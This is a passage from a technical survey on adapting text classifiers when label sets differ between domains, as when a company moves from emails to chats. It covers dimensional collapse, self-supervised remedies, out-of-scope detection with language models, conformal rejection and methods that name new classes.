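For the company, this share is 50/65, or 77%. In the usual splits of four image benchmarks, it is between 8% and 33%. Fang and colleagues divided the same classes differently to raise it to between 67% and 77%, then tested five methods that try to align only the classes found in both label sets. They report source-only scores for two of these tasks. The table gives H-scores in percent.

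| Method | Office-31, Amazon photos to webcam | Office-Home, product photos to real-world photos |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| UAN | 61.8 | 27.3 |
| CMU | 63.8 | 40.3 |
| UniOT | 67.7 | 23.0 |
| DANCE | 47.9 | 61.2 |
| MLNet | 61.9 | 67.7 |

The leading methods lost to the baseline in eight of the ten comparisons. UniOT and MLNet each beat it once, so the paper's conclusion that all the leading methods fell behind the baseline is slightly too strong. UniOT, which had the best average score in the text tests, scored 40 points below the baseline on the Office-Home task.

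### From collapsed vectors to wrong weights

Fang and colleagues trace the failure to dimensional collapse, in which vectors with many coordinates vary in only a few directions. They measure it with the singular values of the vectors' covariance matrix, each of which shows how much the vectors vary along one direction. For example, if every vector has two coordinates and the second is twice the first, the vectors all lie on a line, and one of the two singular values is zero. The classifier can no longer distinguish inputs that differed only in the lost direction.

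When the network was trained only on source labels, several singular values of the target vectors approached zero at a source-private share of 60%, and the collapse was stronger at 75%. The proposed explanation is that source-private classes dominate training, so the encoder keeps the features that separate those classes and loses others that the target needs. In the company's case, 50 of the 60 classes are source-private, so training would favor features that may be useless for the chats.

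Two experiments support this explanation. In one, the network also trained on labelled target images. Labelling 10% of the target images greatly reduced the collapse, and labelling half worked almost as well as labelling all of them. The other used artificial points in two dimensions, with two shared classes and one source-private group. The target vectors kept their structure when the private group had 50 points but collapsed onto a line when it had 2,500.

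The second experiment changed only the number of examples, so one absent class that makes up most of the emails might do more harm than 50 rare ones. The source-private share doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the number of classes.

Collapsed vectors make it harder to decide which inputs to align. Methods such as UAN give each input a weight, ideally 1 if its class is shared and 0 if it is private. Fang and colleagues count a weight as wrong if it is at least 0.5 for a private input or below 0.5 for a shared one. To find out how many wrong weights alignment can tolerate, they introduced errors at different rates into the true division between shared and private classes, then compared shared-class accuracy on Office-Home with the baseline's.

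| Source-private share | Error rate up to which alignment helps | Error rate of estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 0.35 | about 0.3 |
| 75% | 0.2 | above 0.5 |

The estimated weights came from UAN, CMU, the energy score (another uncertainty measure), and distances between vectors. At the 75% share, the choice among them made little difference.

The tolerance for wrong weights shrinks, probably because private emails outnumber shared ones. With 100 emails per class, the company has 1,000 shared emails and 5,000 private ones, which come from absent classes. If 20% of the weights in each group are wrong, alignment includes 800 shared and 1,000 private emails, so 56% of the aligned emails are private. If only 10 classes were absent, alignment would include 800 shared and 200 private emails at the same error rate, so 20% would be private. At a 50% error rate with the original classes,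 83% of the aligned emails are private, the same share as before weighting. Calling every email private would produce fewer errors, since only one in six is shared, but it would leave no emails to align.

Alignment then updates the encoder using this poor selection, and the updated encoder produces the next weights. In the experiments, the error rate rose as training went on, so weights that depend on the model they are meant to correct can get worse in practice, at least on images.

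### Keeping the target vectors spread out

The remedy is to train the encoder on unlabelled target inputs with a self-supervised loss, which needs no labels. Fang and colleagues analyse two such losses. The alignment loss brings together the vectors of two altered versions of the same input, such as two different crops of a photo:

L_align = mean over x of ‖f(T(x)) − f(T′(x))‖²

Here f is the encoder, and T and T′ are random alterations. This loss aligns an input with itself, not one domain with the other. On its own it has a trivial solution, because it is zero when every input gets the same vector. The uniformity loss prevents this by pushing different inputs apart:

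L_uniform = log of the mean over pairs of exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²)

The vectors have length 1, and t is a fixed positive number. With t = 2 and only two inputs, the loss is 0 if their vectors are identical, −4 if they are at right angles and −8 if they point in opposite directions. Training lowers the loss, so it spreads the vectors out.

On the Office-31 task above, the source-only H-score was 64.5%. Adding the alignment loss raised it to 64.6%, adding the uniformity loss raised it to 65.1%, and adding both raised it to 67.2%. The uniformity loss alone removed much of the collapse but added only 0.6 points, so collapse may explain only part of the lost accuracy.

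For the main comparison, Fang and colleagues used SimSiam, another self-supervised method that compares two versions of each image. The table shows average H-scores without and with SimSiam at the high shares of source-private classes.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAN | 48.1 → 79.8 | 25.8 → 59.3 | 41.5 → 89.5 | 14.6 → 40.3 |
| UniOT | 77.4 → 80.9 | 29.7 → 32.5 | 49.9 → 61.1 | 32.6 → 34.3 |
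| MLNet | 64.2 → 65.2 | 61.9 → 64.8 | 75.1 → 80.2 | 47.8 → 48.9 |

Every average improved, and UAN gained by far the most. Fang and colleagues suggest that wrong weights harm UAN most because it explicitly matches the distributions of the inputs it selects. UniOT and MLNet mainly train on target inputs with confident predictions. On the Office-Home task, UAN scored 72.3% with SimSiam and 71.8% with the alignment and uniformity losses, so the exact choice of loss seems to matter little.

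The gains do not always make adaptation worthwhile. On the same Office-Home task, UniOT rose from 23.0% to 29.1%, which is still less than half the baseline's 63.2%. On the Office-31 task, MLNet fell from 61.9% to 60.5%.

UAN also gained a lot without extreme mismatch. With the usual split of Office-31, the remedy raised its average from 63.5% to 88.6%, a gain of 25 points, compared with 32 when a high share of classes was absent. UniOT gained 0.4 points with the usual split and 3.5 at the high share. Both gained more when more classes were absent, as the explanation predicts, but much of UAN's improvement must have another cause.

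Applying the remedy to text requires two versions of a message that both belong to the same class. A cropped photo of a mug usually still shows a mug, but removing one word from "where did my points go" may remove the only sign that it is about the loyalty scheme. UDALM's word prediction on target texts is also self-supervised and might limit collapse, although it doesn't explicitly push different texts apart. Nobody seems to have tested either approach on text with so many absent classes.

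### The untested region on text

The class counts published by Kim and colleagues show how far the 2023 text benchmark is from these conditions.

| Collection | Source-private share of all classes | Source-private share of source classes |
|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | 4/11 = 36% | 4/7 = 57% |
| Amazon | 10/31 = 32% | 10/21 = 48% |
| CLINC-150 | 3/10 = 30% | 3/7 = 43% |
| MASSIVE | 5/18 = 28% | 5/13 = 38% |
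| High-share image splits | 67–77% | 80–83% |

The last column seems closer to the proposed cause of collapse, because the encoder learns its classes from the emails. Adding new classes to the chats lowers the overlap as a share of all classes but leaves the emails unchanged. By either measure, none of the eight text pairs has as little overlap as the settings where the image methods failed. UniOT's good results on text are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform for a company where only 10 of 60 classes carry over.

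No published text experiment seems to test universal adaptation when the label sets overlap very little. The closest result is a limiting case in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), a study of programs that recognise what users want. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 96.8% accuracy on requests to one app and 0% on requests to another. Its output layer contained none of the second app's labels, so the 0% was inevitable and is not evidence of collapse. If the apps share no classes, even a perfect universal method could only mark every request "unknown".

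Existing data would allow a proper test. If a classifier trained on all 150 narrow intents in CLINC-150 were adapted to requests from one broad group, such as banking, about 90% of the intents would be source-private. The target requests would also need to differ in style and include some new intents.

### New classes close to old ones

Some new classes are harder to detect than others, which a count of classes doesn't capture. A question about loyalty points, for example, is much harder to separate from billing than a job application is. The difficulty also depends on how varied the old classes are. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (Ren, Guo and Yan, 2026), a paper on images, points out that inputs within one shared class can differ more than a private class differs from another shared class. In that case, a rule that treats distant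 inputs as unknown fails.

Suppose billing emails form two groups on a line, with refund complaints near position 0 and invoice questions near position 10, so their common centre is at 5. A loyalty message at position 3 is only 2 from the centre, while every billing message is about 5 from it, so any cut-off that accepts billing also accepts the loyalty message. Comparing the message with the nearest group works better. If refund complaints all lie within 1 of position 0, the loyalty message is clearly outside their group.

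Ren and colleagues build this idea into a form of optimal transport that allows matches only between inputs with the same label. The target inputs are unlabelled, so the method uses predicted labels. It generally outperformed earlier methods on images, but only in the open and partial cases. On text, a local rule would also be sensitive to style. If slang moved a refund complaint from 0 to 3, the complaint would lie in the same place as the loyalty message.

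Recent text experiments show how much closeness matters. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* compares two detectors built on the language model Gemma 2. One uses a likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under the original model with its probability under a version fine-tuned on known texts. The other learns which internal features usually follow one another from layer to layer and flags unusual sequences. The table gives AUROC for the smaller of two models.

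| Known texts | Unknown texts | Likelihood ratio | Feature sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | four other collections | 0.998–0.999 | 0.917–0.985 |
| SNIPS, five intents | two other SNIPS intents | 0.975 | 0.970 |
| CLINC-150, 150 intents | its out-of-domain requests | 0.866 | 0.739 |
| AG News, one topic | the other three topics | 0.73–0.82 | 0.88–0.98 |

The likelihood ratio is almost perfect on texts from other collections but much weaker on new topics from the same collection, where the feature sequences do better. A company that compared detectors on unrelated texts would have chosen the worse one for new topics in AG News. Texts from one collection also need not be close in meaning. In SNIPS, the known intents concern music, books and films, and the unknown ones concern weather and restaurants.

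Some of the errors on AG News involved articles that could reasonably fit either label, because business overlaps with science and technology. When business was the known class, the unknown articles that looked most familiar were science and technology stories about earnings, such as one on higher profits at Intel. When science and technology was the known class, they were business stories about software and telecom networks. A better detector could not remove all such errors without learning how these stories are usually labelled in AG News.

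Results on several intent collections can easily give a misleading picture of closeness. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, a software library that trains text classifiers automatically, define four distances for unknown texts:

- Close: new classes from the same broad category as a known class.
- Mid: new classes from other categories in the same collection.
- Far: texts from another collection.
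- Very far: random strings of letters.

Without labelled unknown texts in training, the library's F1 score for the unknown class was 0.43 on the bank requests in BANKING77 and 0.76 on SNIPS. This gap could come entirely from how rare the unknown texts are in each dataset. Their number roughly equals the size of one large known class, so they are much rarer among the roughly 60 known classes of BANKING77 than among the five or six of SNIPS. A detector that flagged 90% of unknown texts and 3% of known ones would have an F1 of about 0.48 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. The similarity of banking intents is a less likely explanation, because the scores combine mid, far and very far texts in equal parts and include no close ones.

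Separate results for each distance would answer the question. The close group matters most for universal adaptation because a company's new services often resemble its old ones.

### Classes that split or merge

A company may also rearrange its classes without receiving any new kind of message. Suppose the chat team splits billing into refunds and invoices. Going by the names, billing has disappeared and two new classes have appeared. If the team instead merges billing and delivery into a class called orders, both old names disappear.

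After a merge, the company can keep the old classifier and rename its "billing" and "delivery" outputs to "orders". After a split, the classifier can still recognise billing messages, but it was trained on email labels that don't separate refunds from invoices. Marking all these messages "unknown" would discard a useful prediction, while labelling them only "billing" would be incomplete. The H-score has no category for an answer that is right but too broad.

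The MASSIVE pair in the 2023 benchmark has a similar ambiguity. Its two domains share 8 of 18 broad classes but none of the narrow intents within them. A detector that correctly flagged each new narrow intent as unknown would score zero on the shared classes.

This also affects how to interpret MASSIVE's domain gap, the largest of the eight pairs. The lost accuracy probably comes from new intents grouped under old class names, which would count as a category gap if the labels were finer. Doing well on MASSIVE therefore shows that a method generalises across intents, but not that it can handle chat slang.

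### Same name, different definition

Two settings can also use the same class name for different things. Their label sets may then overlap completely by name, giving a commonness of 1, even though the correct answers differ. *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER* (2025) found such a case in collections of security reports with labelled names. The definitions in the original papers suggested that labels in different collections matched well, but the labelled examples did not match. One collection, CyNER, uses the organisation label for companies that have acted maliciously but the malware label for the code names of hacker groups.

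Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, measured the effect for five emotions shared by three text collections. They trained one RoBERTa encoder with a separate output layer for each collection and applied all three layers to the same texts. Of 2,765 social media texts, the layer trained on BRIGHTER flagged 71% as fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions flagged 8%. But the two layers ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. They differed mainly in how much fear a text needed to be flagged, which a different threshold could largely correct.

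Most of the disagreement seems to reflect how often each collection uses the fear label. GoEmotions has a separate class for nervousness, but combining it with fear barely reduced the disagreement.

For surprise, the layers trained on BRIGHTER and on XED, a collection of film subtitles, ranked the BRIGHTER texts differently, with a correlation of only 0.33. Of the 103 texts that the BRIGHTER layer ranked in its top quarter and the XED layer ranked in its bottom quarter, the BRIGHTER annotators had marked 64% as surprise, compared with 29% of all texts. Changing the threshold cannot fix this disagreement, because the texts are in the wrong order.

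Separate classifiers that were moved from one collection to another lost 55% of their ability to discriminate, compared with classifiers trained on the target collection. For surprise, the loss was 82%. These losses reflect differences in both the kind of text and the definitions, and the experiments don't separate the two.

Unlabelled target texts did not help correct the predicted probabilities. Öhman and Koufakou measured how much the average squared error of these probabilities exceeded that of a classifier trained on the target. The excess was 0.112 before correction. A standard method that estimates class proportions from unlabelled target texts raised it to 0.122, while a simple shift fitted on labelled target texts lowered it to 0.031. The method using unlabelled texts assumes, much as open set label shift does, that the distribution of texts within each class stays the same, which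 is false when the definition of a class changes.

*Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) also found that adaptation can hurt hate speech classifiers. It transferred BERT classifiers between three collections that all use the labels "hate" and "not hate", but with slightly different meanings. In one collection, 70% of the hate examples are tweets that most annotators had called offensive and at least one had called hateful, while another leaves out posts that most annotators called offensive. Training BERT on its own confident predictions for target texts lowered the average AUROC over six transfers from 0.672 to 0.647. AUROC rose in one transfer and fell in three. In the other two, no prediction was confident enough to use.

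The label names match, so this is nominally closed-set adaptation, and a detector has no unknown class to flag. Self-training can easily reinforce the old definition because the model treats its own predictions as correct. The three collections also differ in how researchers sampled the texts, so the change of definition may explain only part of the drop in performance.

If the chat team decides that missing loyalty points now count as billing, the text of the emails and chats stays the same, so only labelled chats can show the change. In the hate speech tests, training on 200 randomly chosen target texts with human labels raised the average AUROC from 0.672 to 0.765.

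## Do large language models remove the problem?

A large language model can classify a message by following written instructions. The prompt lists the classes, defines each one and includes "none of these" as an option. If missing loyalty points now count as billing, the company can add that to the definition without labelling any chats.

This changes what "unknown" means. For the methods described so far, an unknown message is one that differs from the training data or that the classifier labels with low confidence. A language model has probably been trained on text about loyalty schemes, and it may interpret "where did my points go" correctly. The message is unknown only because no class on the company's list covers it. Slang should also matter less, because these models have been trained on a lot of informal writing.

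### The definition sets the boundary

The boundary of a class now depends on its description. All three rows below use the same message and model.

| Definition of billing in the prompt | Correct output for "where did my points go" |
|---|---|
| Charges, invoices and refunds in money | unknown |
| Anything of value that the company owes a customer | billing |
| Problems with payments and accounts | unclear |

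Two careful people could disagree under the third definition, so a better model can't settle the answer, but a sharper definition can. The emails and chats alone could not show whether the 150 messages about missing points belonged under billing. One sentence in the prompt can state whether the company pays refunds as points. Universal adaptation doesn't normally supply this extra information, which has to come from somebody who already knows about the points.

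The prompt also doesn't show which classes no longer appear in the new data. Warranty is still on the list, so the model may put "broke after a week, want my money back" there instead of under billing.

Vague labels cause errors in practice. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters the label names without definitions or examples. On 500 requests from MASSIVE, the most common error for 21 of the 41 was labeling a "play music" request as "music query". The models came from many families, so the labels are a more likely cause than the models. The models were small and mostly older, and the prompts had no "none of these" option.

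A clear definition can still fail to match the labels. Staff may have filed emails under billing by unwritten habits, in which case the prompt describes a different class from the one in the training data. Adding some labelled emails to the prompt would help, but none of them would mention points.

### Tests with a "none of these" option

The clearest result in favour of language models comes from CLINC-150, including its out-of-domain requests. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* compared Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the label names, with a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on labelled requests, including out-of-domain ones.

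| Model | Accuracy on the 150 intents | Out-of-domain requests flagged | Overall accuracy | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

The H-scores are calculated from the first two columns. The models have similar overall accuracy, but Haiku was much better at flagging requests outside the list and somewhat worse at sorting the rest. The collection has been public since 2019, so some of it may have been in Haiku's training data. The known and unknown requests also share a style, so the result applies only to the category gap.

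The same study also tested changed wording on 120 requests, which were turned into speech, mixed with noise and transcribed again. At the highest noise level, with an average word error rate of 28.9%, Haiku's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%, while a simple word-count classifier's fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. This suggests a smaller domain gap for the language model, though transcription errors differ from chat slang and the comparison leaves out RoBERTa.

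In another experiment, Haiku scored 94.3% on one app's requests and 93.9% on another's, without any training. But it received the correct label list for each app, which a company doesn't have if it doesn't know which classes its chats contain.

Language models did much worse in a study of conversations among several people. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) used dialogues from TV shows, with 30 intents, and dialogues between visitors and a hospital's receptionist robot, with eight. Three language models received the list of intents, an out-of-scope label and the preceding utterances. For comparison, the researchers trained BERT five times on ten labelled examples per intent and treated an utterance as out of scope when the five runs disagreed too much.

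The reported F1 scores are for the out-of-scope label. On the hospital dialogues, the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 133 known utterances and 27 out-of-scope ones. Those counts give the following accuracies.

| Model | Known utterances correct | Out-of-scope utterances flagged | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ten examples per intent | 50.4% | 23 of 27 | 63.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 65.4% | 3 of 27 | 19.0% |
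| Llama-3 70B | 87.2% | 1 of 27 | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 89.5% | 7 of 27 | 40.2% |

Llama-3 classified the known utterances well but almost never used the out-of-scope label. BERT flagged most of the out-of-scope utterances, partly because it also flagged many known ones. On the TV dialogues, DeepSeek-R1 reached 41.2% accuracy on known intents and BERT only 10.5%, but BERT had the higher out-of-scope F1, at 49.4% against 35.1%. Human annotators reached 64.3% accuracy on known intents and 62.8% out-of-scope F1, so some of the intents are hard for anyone to tell apart. Offering these language models an out-of-scope label did not make them use it, but they date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about models available now.

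Evidence from newer models is scarce. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) tested six hosted models on 900 everyday requests and support tickets, half of which had no correct option on their list. Three Claude 5.5 models got 57.0% to 60.3% of decisions right, and three models from the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 series got 58.0% to 59.9%. Always answering "none of these" would have scored 50%.

This is a surprisingly small lead over a rule that ignores the ticket's text. But the figures combine two kinds of error, and support queues are hard to tell apart by name. In many of the cases without a correct option, Marín had removed the ticket's own queue from the list, but a similar queue that a reasonable person would accept may have remained. The low scores may reflect vague labels as much as weak models. Marín also built the benchmark to accompany a competing model, so an independent test would be useful.

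The models differed much more in their confidence. When no option was correct, the GPT models still chose one with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 in 23% to 26% of cases, compared with less than 2% for the Claude models. A company that relied on stated confidence to find doubtful messages would miss many of the GPT models' errors.

The wording of the "unknown" option also matters. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) varied how prompts offered this option for reasoning questions and attributed some abstentions to the prompt. For images, *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) replaced the correct answer with "none of the above". When the other options left out the class names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "none of the above" less than 4% of the time on two datasets. Class definitions may therefore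 work poorly without class names, at least for small models.

### Training a model to reject every option

A model can also learn to answer "none of these" from labelled emails if the correct class is removed from the list. An email about a late parcel is an example of "delivery" when the list includes that class, and of "none of these" when the list contains only billing, warranty and job applications.

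Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, use this trick in a system called UDRIL. It saves time by passing only uncertain messages to a language model:

1. DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, ranks the known classes for a message.
2. A separate score measures how badly a combination of typical training vectors reproduces the message's vector.
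3. If this error is low, the system keeps DistilBERT's first choice.
4. Otherwise Llama 3.1-8B reads descriptions of the three highest-ranked classes and either picks one or answers "out of scope".

Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on only five messages per class. They used each message twice, once with the correct class among the three and once without it. They tested this on 6,492 real messages from a commercial dialogue system with 42 intents. When every message went to Llama, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope messages flagged from 40.3% to 69.8%, and accuracy on known intents from 76.8% to 85.6%. But only about half the messages it flagged were out of scope, with or without fine-tuning.

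On three public collections of chatbot messages, UDRIL's results correspond to H-scores of 79.7%, 78.5% and 63.9%, compared with 74.0%, 75.8% and 57.4% for an earlier two-step method with Mistral-7B. On the third collection, from an online gaming company, the ranking depends on the metric. The earlier method had the better F1 there because it flagged 95% of the out-of-scope messages, which make up about 68% of the test set, although it got only 41% of the known messages right.

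Routing reintroduces the original problem at the third step. If DistilBERT's encoder places "where did my points go" among the billing emails, the error is low and the system doesn't send the message to Llama. Llama can therefore correct mistakes only on messages that the familiarity score flags.

Castillo-López and colleagues also passed uncertain cases from BERT to a large language model, but listed only the most probable classes according to BERT, adding them in order until their total probability reached 0.85. On the hospital dialogues, this halved the list on average and raised the number of out-of-scope utterances that DeepSeek-R1 flagged from 6 to 9 of 27. However, the shortened list contained the right class just over 90% of the time. When the right class is missing, a model that correctly answers "none of these" to the prompt wrongly labels the message as out of scope.

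ZeroPoint, Marín's own model, applies the trick to a small encoder that reads the message and all the class names together. It gives each class y a depth a_y, which is higher when the class fits better, and turns the depths into weights:

w_y = exp(a_y / T) − 1

The "none of these" answer has the fixed weight exp(b), and each answer's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In the released model, T is 0.258 and b is 4.52. Suppose the message about points has depths of 0.60 for billing, 0.10 for delivery and 0.05 for warranty. These classes get weights of 9.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and "none of these" gets 91.8, so its probability is 0.90. A softmax over the three classes alone would give billing a probability of 0.79.

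The correct class was missing from 30% of ZeroPoint's training lists. Marín found that these examples mattered more than the formula, since a model with an ordinary extra class for rejection made as many correct decisions when trained on the same data. ZeroPoint decided correctly in 53.6% of the 900 cases, several points below the hosted models. It abstained in 68% of the cases without a correct option but chose the right option in only about 39% of the others.

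### Conformal rejection under a domain shift

Prompting a language model gives no guarantee about how often it will wrongly reject a text from a known class. Conformal calibration provides that guarantee by setting the rejection threshold using known-class texts held out from training. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the vectors inside a language model, without changing the model's parameters. It trains a linear classifier on the vectors of known-class texts and some examples of unknown ones, using the layer where the classifier best separates the two groups. The classifier gives high scores to texts that appear to belong to no known class.

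Let M be the number of calibration messages and ε the intended rate of false rejections. The threshold τ is the score that a share 1 − ε of the calibration messages do not exceed. The guarantee is then

P(S(x) > τ) ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1) for a new message x from a known class

With 999 emails and ε = 0.05, the system rejects at most 5.1% of future known messages on average. This is close to the 95% rule from the threshold recipe, but the bound includes an extra 0.1 percentage points for the limited number of emails. The guarantee doesn't cover unknown messages. Even a score that carries no information about whether a message is in scope would meet it by rejecting 5% of all messages.

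The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and future messages together would not change their joint distribution. Next week's emails might satisfy this, but chats do not because their style distinguishes them from the emails. Slang can therefore push far more than 5% of the billing and delivery chats past the threshold, as with the 95% rule, without contradicting the guarantee.

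A test by Li and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They treated 38 of the 77 intents in BANKING77, a dataset of bank requests, as known. One test set contained requests with the other 39 intents, and another contained 500 paraphrases, written by Qwen2.5-14B, of requests with known intents. A good system would reject most of the first set and about 5% of the second. The table also includes a check with ordinary film-review sentences from the same collection as their calibration texts.

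| Score computed from the vectors | New intents rejected | Paraphrases of known intents rejected | Unchanged film-review sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 4% | 13% | 6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 18% | 100% | 5% |
| Distance from the main directions of variation | 12% | 89% | 5% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 9% | 73% | 5% |

Calibration worked as expected on unchanged texts but failed on paraphrases. All three distances changed far more with new wording than with new intents. The linear classifier rejected fewer paraphrases but missed nearly all the new intents. A language model can therefore encode a lot of information about banking while simple scores on its vectors still fail to distinguish the domain gap from the category gap.

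Unrelated texts were easy to reject in one test and hard to reject in another. When the known texts were film reviews, each of these four scores rejected at least 98% of sentences from a translation collection. This fits the contrast between near and far unknowns in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. When the known texts were forum posts and the unknown ones were sentence pairs from a reasoning task, the linear classifier rejected only 40% and the three distances rejected almost none.

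SCOPE also monitors a stream of messages for more rejections than the guarantee allows. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by p/ε̄ after each rejection and by (1 − p)/(1 − ε̄) after each acceptance, where ε̄ is the guaranteed limit on the rejection rate and p is a higher rate chosen in advance. With ε̄ = 0.051 and p = 0.5, a rejection multiplies the evidence by 9.8 and an acceptance by 0.53. If the true rejection rate never exceeds ε̄, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A stream of chats with 35% rejections would typically reach 20 within about ten messages.

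The company would learn from the alarm that something had changed, but not whether customers had adopted slang or asked about a new service. In the experiments, the three distance scores triggered the alarm on every stream of paraphrases, although the intents were all known.

Recalibrating on chats would restore the guarantee. With 99 chats from shared classes and ε = 0.05, the limit is 6%. But somebody has to read the chats and leave out the loyalty messages. If 60% of chats belong to shared classes, that means labelling about 165 to get 99, whereas universal adaptation assumes the chats are unlabelled.

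SCOPE tests changed wording and new intents on the same requests, but it tests them separately. No text study with a language model seems to vary the domain, the source-private classes and the target-private classes together.

### Searching for the names of new classes

Image researchers have gone further by using class names in universal adaptation. Their methods rely on models such as CLIP, which gives a picture of a mug and the word "mug" similar vectors. Names have no lighting or drawing style, so they can serve as fixed reference points when the images change.

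TASC, by He, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Target Semantics Clustering via Text Representations for Robust Universal Domain Adaptation*, looks for a set of nouns that describes the target images. It begins with the source class names and fills the rest of the list, usually up to 100 entries, with random nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. It then goes through the list many times. For each added noun, it tries 300 random replacements and keeps the best one, or drops the entry if the list works better without it. It never replaces a source name, but it can drop one. The search minimises

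L = mean entropy of the class probabilities − 0.6 × entropy of the average class probabilities

The first term favours nouns that let the model classify each image confidently, and the second prevents all the images from falling under one noun. If the method worked on the chats, it would replace "warranty" with something like "reward".

After the search, TASC tunes the encoders on both domains. It scores an input by comparing its best match among the source names with its best match among the nouns on the final list:

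score = max_i (1 − e_i) × sim(x, source name i) − max_j e_j × sim(x, noun j)

The weights e_i and e_j run from 0 to 1 and are low for names that have a clear counterpart in the other list. Suppose the message about points has a similarity of 0.60 to "billing", with e = 0.1, and 0.80 to "reward", with e = 0.9. Its score is 0.54 − 0.72 = −0.18. A refund message with similarities of 0.80 and 0.30 gets 0.72 − 0.27 = 0.45. TASC fits two bell curves to the scores of all target inputs and derives the threshold from them, so the threshold doesn't have to be set in advance.

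*Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* proposes a method called TLSA that names the images one at a time. An image-and-text model answers five differently worded questions about what an image shows, and the majority answer becomes a candidate name. TLSA then removes bad candidates in three steps:

1. It drops synonyms of source names with the help of WordNet.
2. It takes the five names that CLIP finds most similar to the image and keeps those above a cut-off computed from their scores. If a source name is among them, the image counts as shared.
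3. It drops candidates that are rare compared with the most frequent name, with a limit of 1%.

A single classifier uses the remaining candidates alongside the source names, and it labels any image that matches a candidate "unknown". The second step matters because the model may give a source class a different name, such as "bag" for a backpack or "Panasonic" for a monitor. Leaving out the third step had the largest effect on the VisDA benchmark, where the H-score fell from 86.3% to 47.3%.

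Both papers compare their method with UniOT on the same version of CLIP. The table gives average H-scores in percent for the open-partial case.

| Benchmark | UniOT in the TASC paper | TASC | UniOT in the TLSA paper | TLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Office-Home | 86.3 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 91.3 |
| DomainNet | 67.3 | 73.3 | 65.6 | 75.4 |
| VisDA | 75.3 | 90.4 | 58.2 | 86.3 |

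Names helped on all four benchmarks, and TLSA achieved this without any training. UniOT's own scores differ by up to 17 points between the papers, probably because one paper tuned CLIP's encoders and the other kept them frozen, so the table can't show whether TASC or TLSA is better. Training TLSA's classifier on its own confident predictions raised its average over all four cases and benchmarks from 82.3% to 83.9%.

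Parts of both methods should carry over to text. A language model can propose a name for each chat, and rare names are easy to drop. In MOSLD-Bench, Costache and colleagues already prompt a model to name new classes alongside a list of known ones. Dropping unused source names would especially help a company with 50 absent classes. TASC attempts this, while TLSA keeps all the source names.

The matching step looks harder for text. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, but an ordinary text encoder may not place a complaint near the name of its class. Single nouns also describe objects better than they describe what a customer wants. "Where did my points go" and "how do I earn points" would both match "points", though a company might put them in different classes. A model may well give "refund pls" the name "refund", which is neither a synonym of billing nor a new class. Nearly every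 class would have the same problem as the bag and the backpack. Short phrases or full definitions might work better than nouns, but neither paper tests them on text.

### Reasons to keep a small classifier

Price is a weak argument against language models unless there are very many messages. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* reports a cost of $0.25 per 1,000 requests for Claude Haiku 4.5, so classifying the company's 1,000 chats would cost $0.25 and classifying a million would cost $250. Speed is a better argument against them. Haiku took 981 milliseconds for a typical request, while RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds. The six hosted models in Marín's test took between 0.8 and 2.3 seconds, while ZeroPoint took 42 milliseconds on two processor cores. A two-second delay hardly matters when a person will answer the chat, but it is a problem in a spoken conversation.

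Privacy may decide the matter for some companies. Customer messages contain names, addresses and order details, and using a hosted model means sending them to another firm. Running an open-weight model on the company's own machines avoids this but needs suitable hardware. It also gives the company access to the model's internal vectors, which SCOPE requires. The hosted models in Marín's test returned only an answer and a stated confidence.

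Small classifiers are still improving. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, use a frozen encoder with 22 million parameters to decide whether a request is in scope. They split each known class into two clusters and reject a request that lies outside all of them. This suits classes with varied requests, such as billing. In all their tests, the method had a higher out-of-scope F1 than seven other small-model methods. Its score fell as the share of known classes rose, but part of this drop must come from the test itself, because fewer of its messages are then out of scope.

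*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) trains only 1.5 million parameters on top of two frozen encoders. Before that, it adapts one encoder to unlabelled text from the setting where the classifier will work by training it to recognise sentences with missing words. The company could do the same with its chats. But neither study moves labelled classes to a new domain, and both set their boundaries on known classes, so slang could still cause false rejections.

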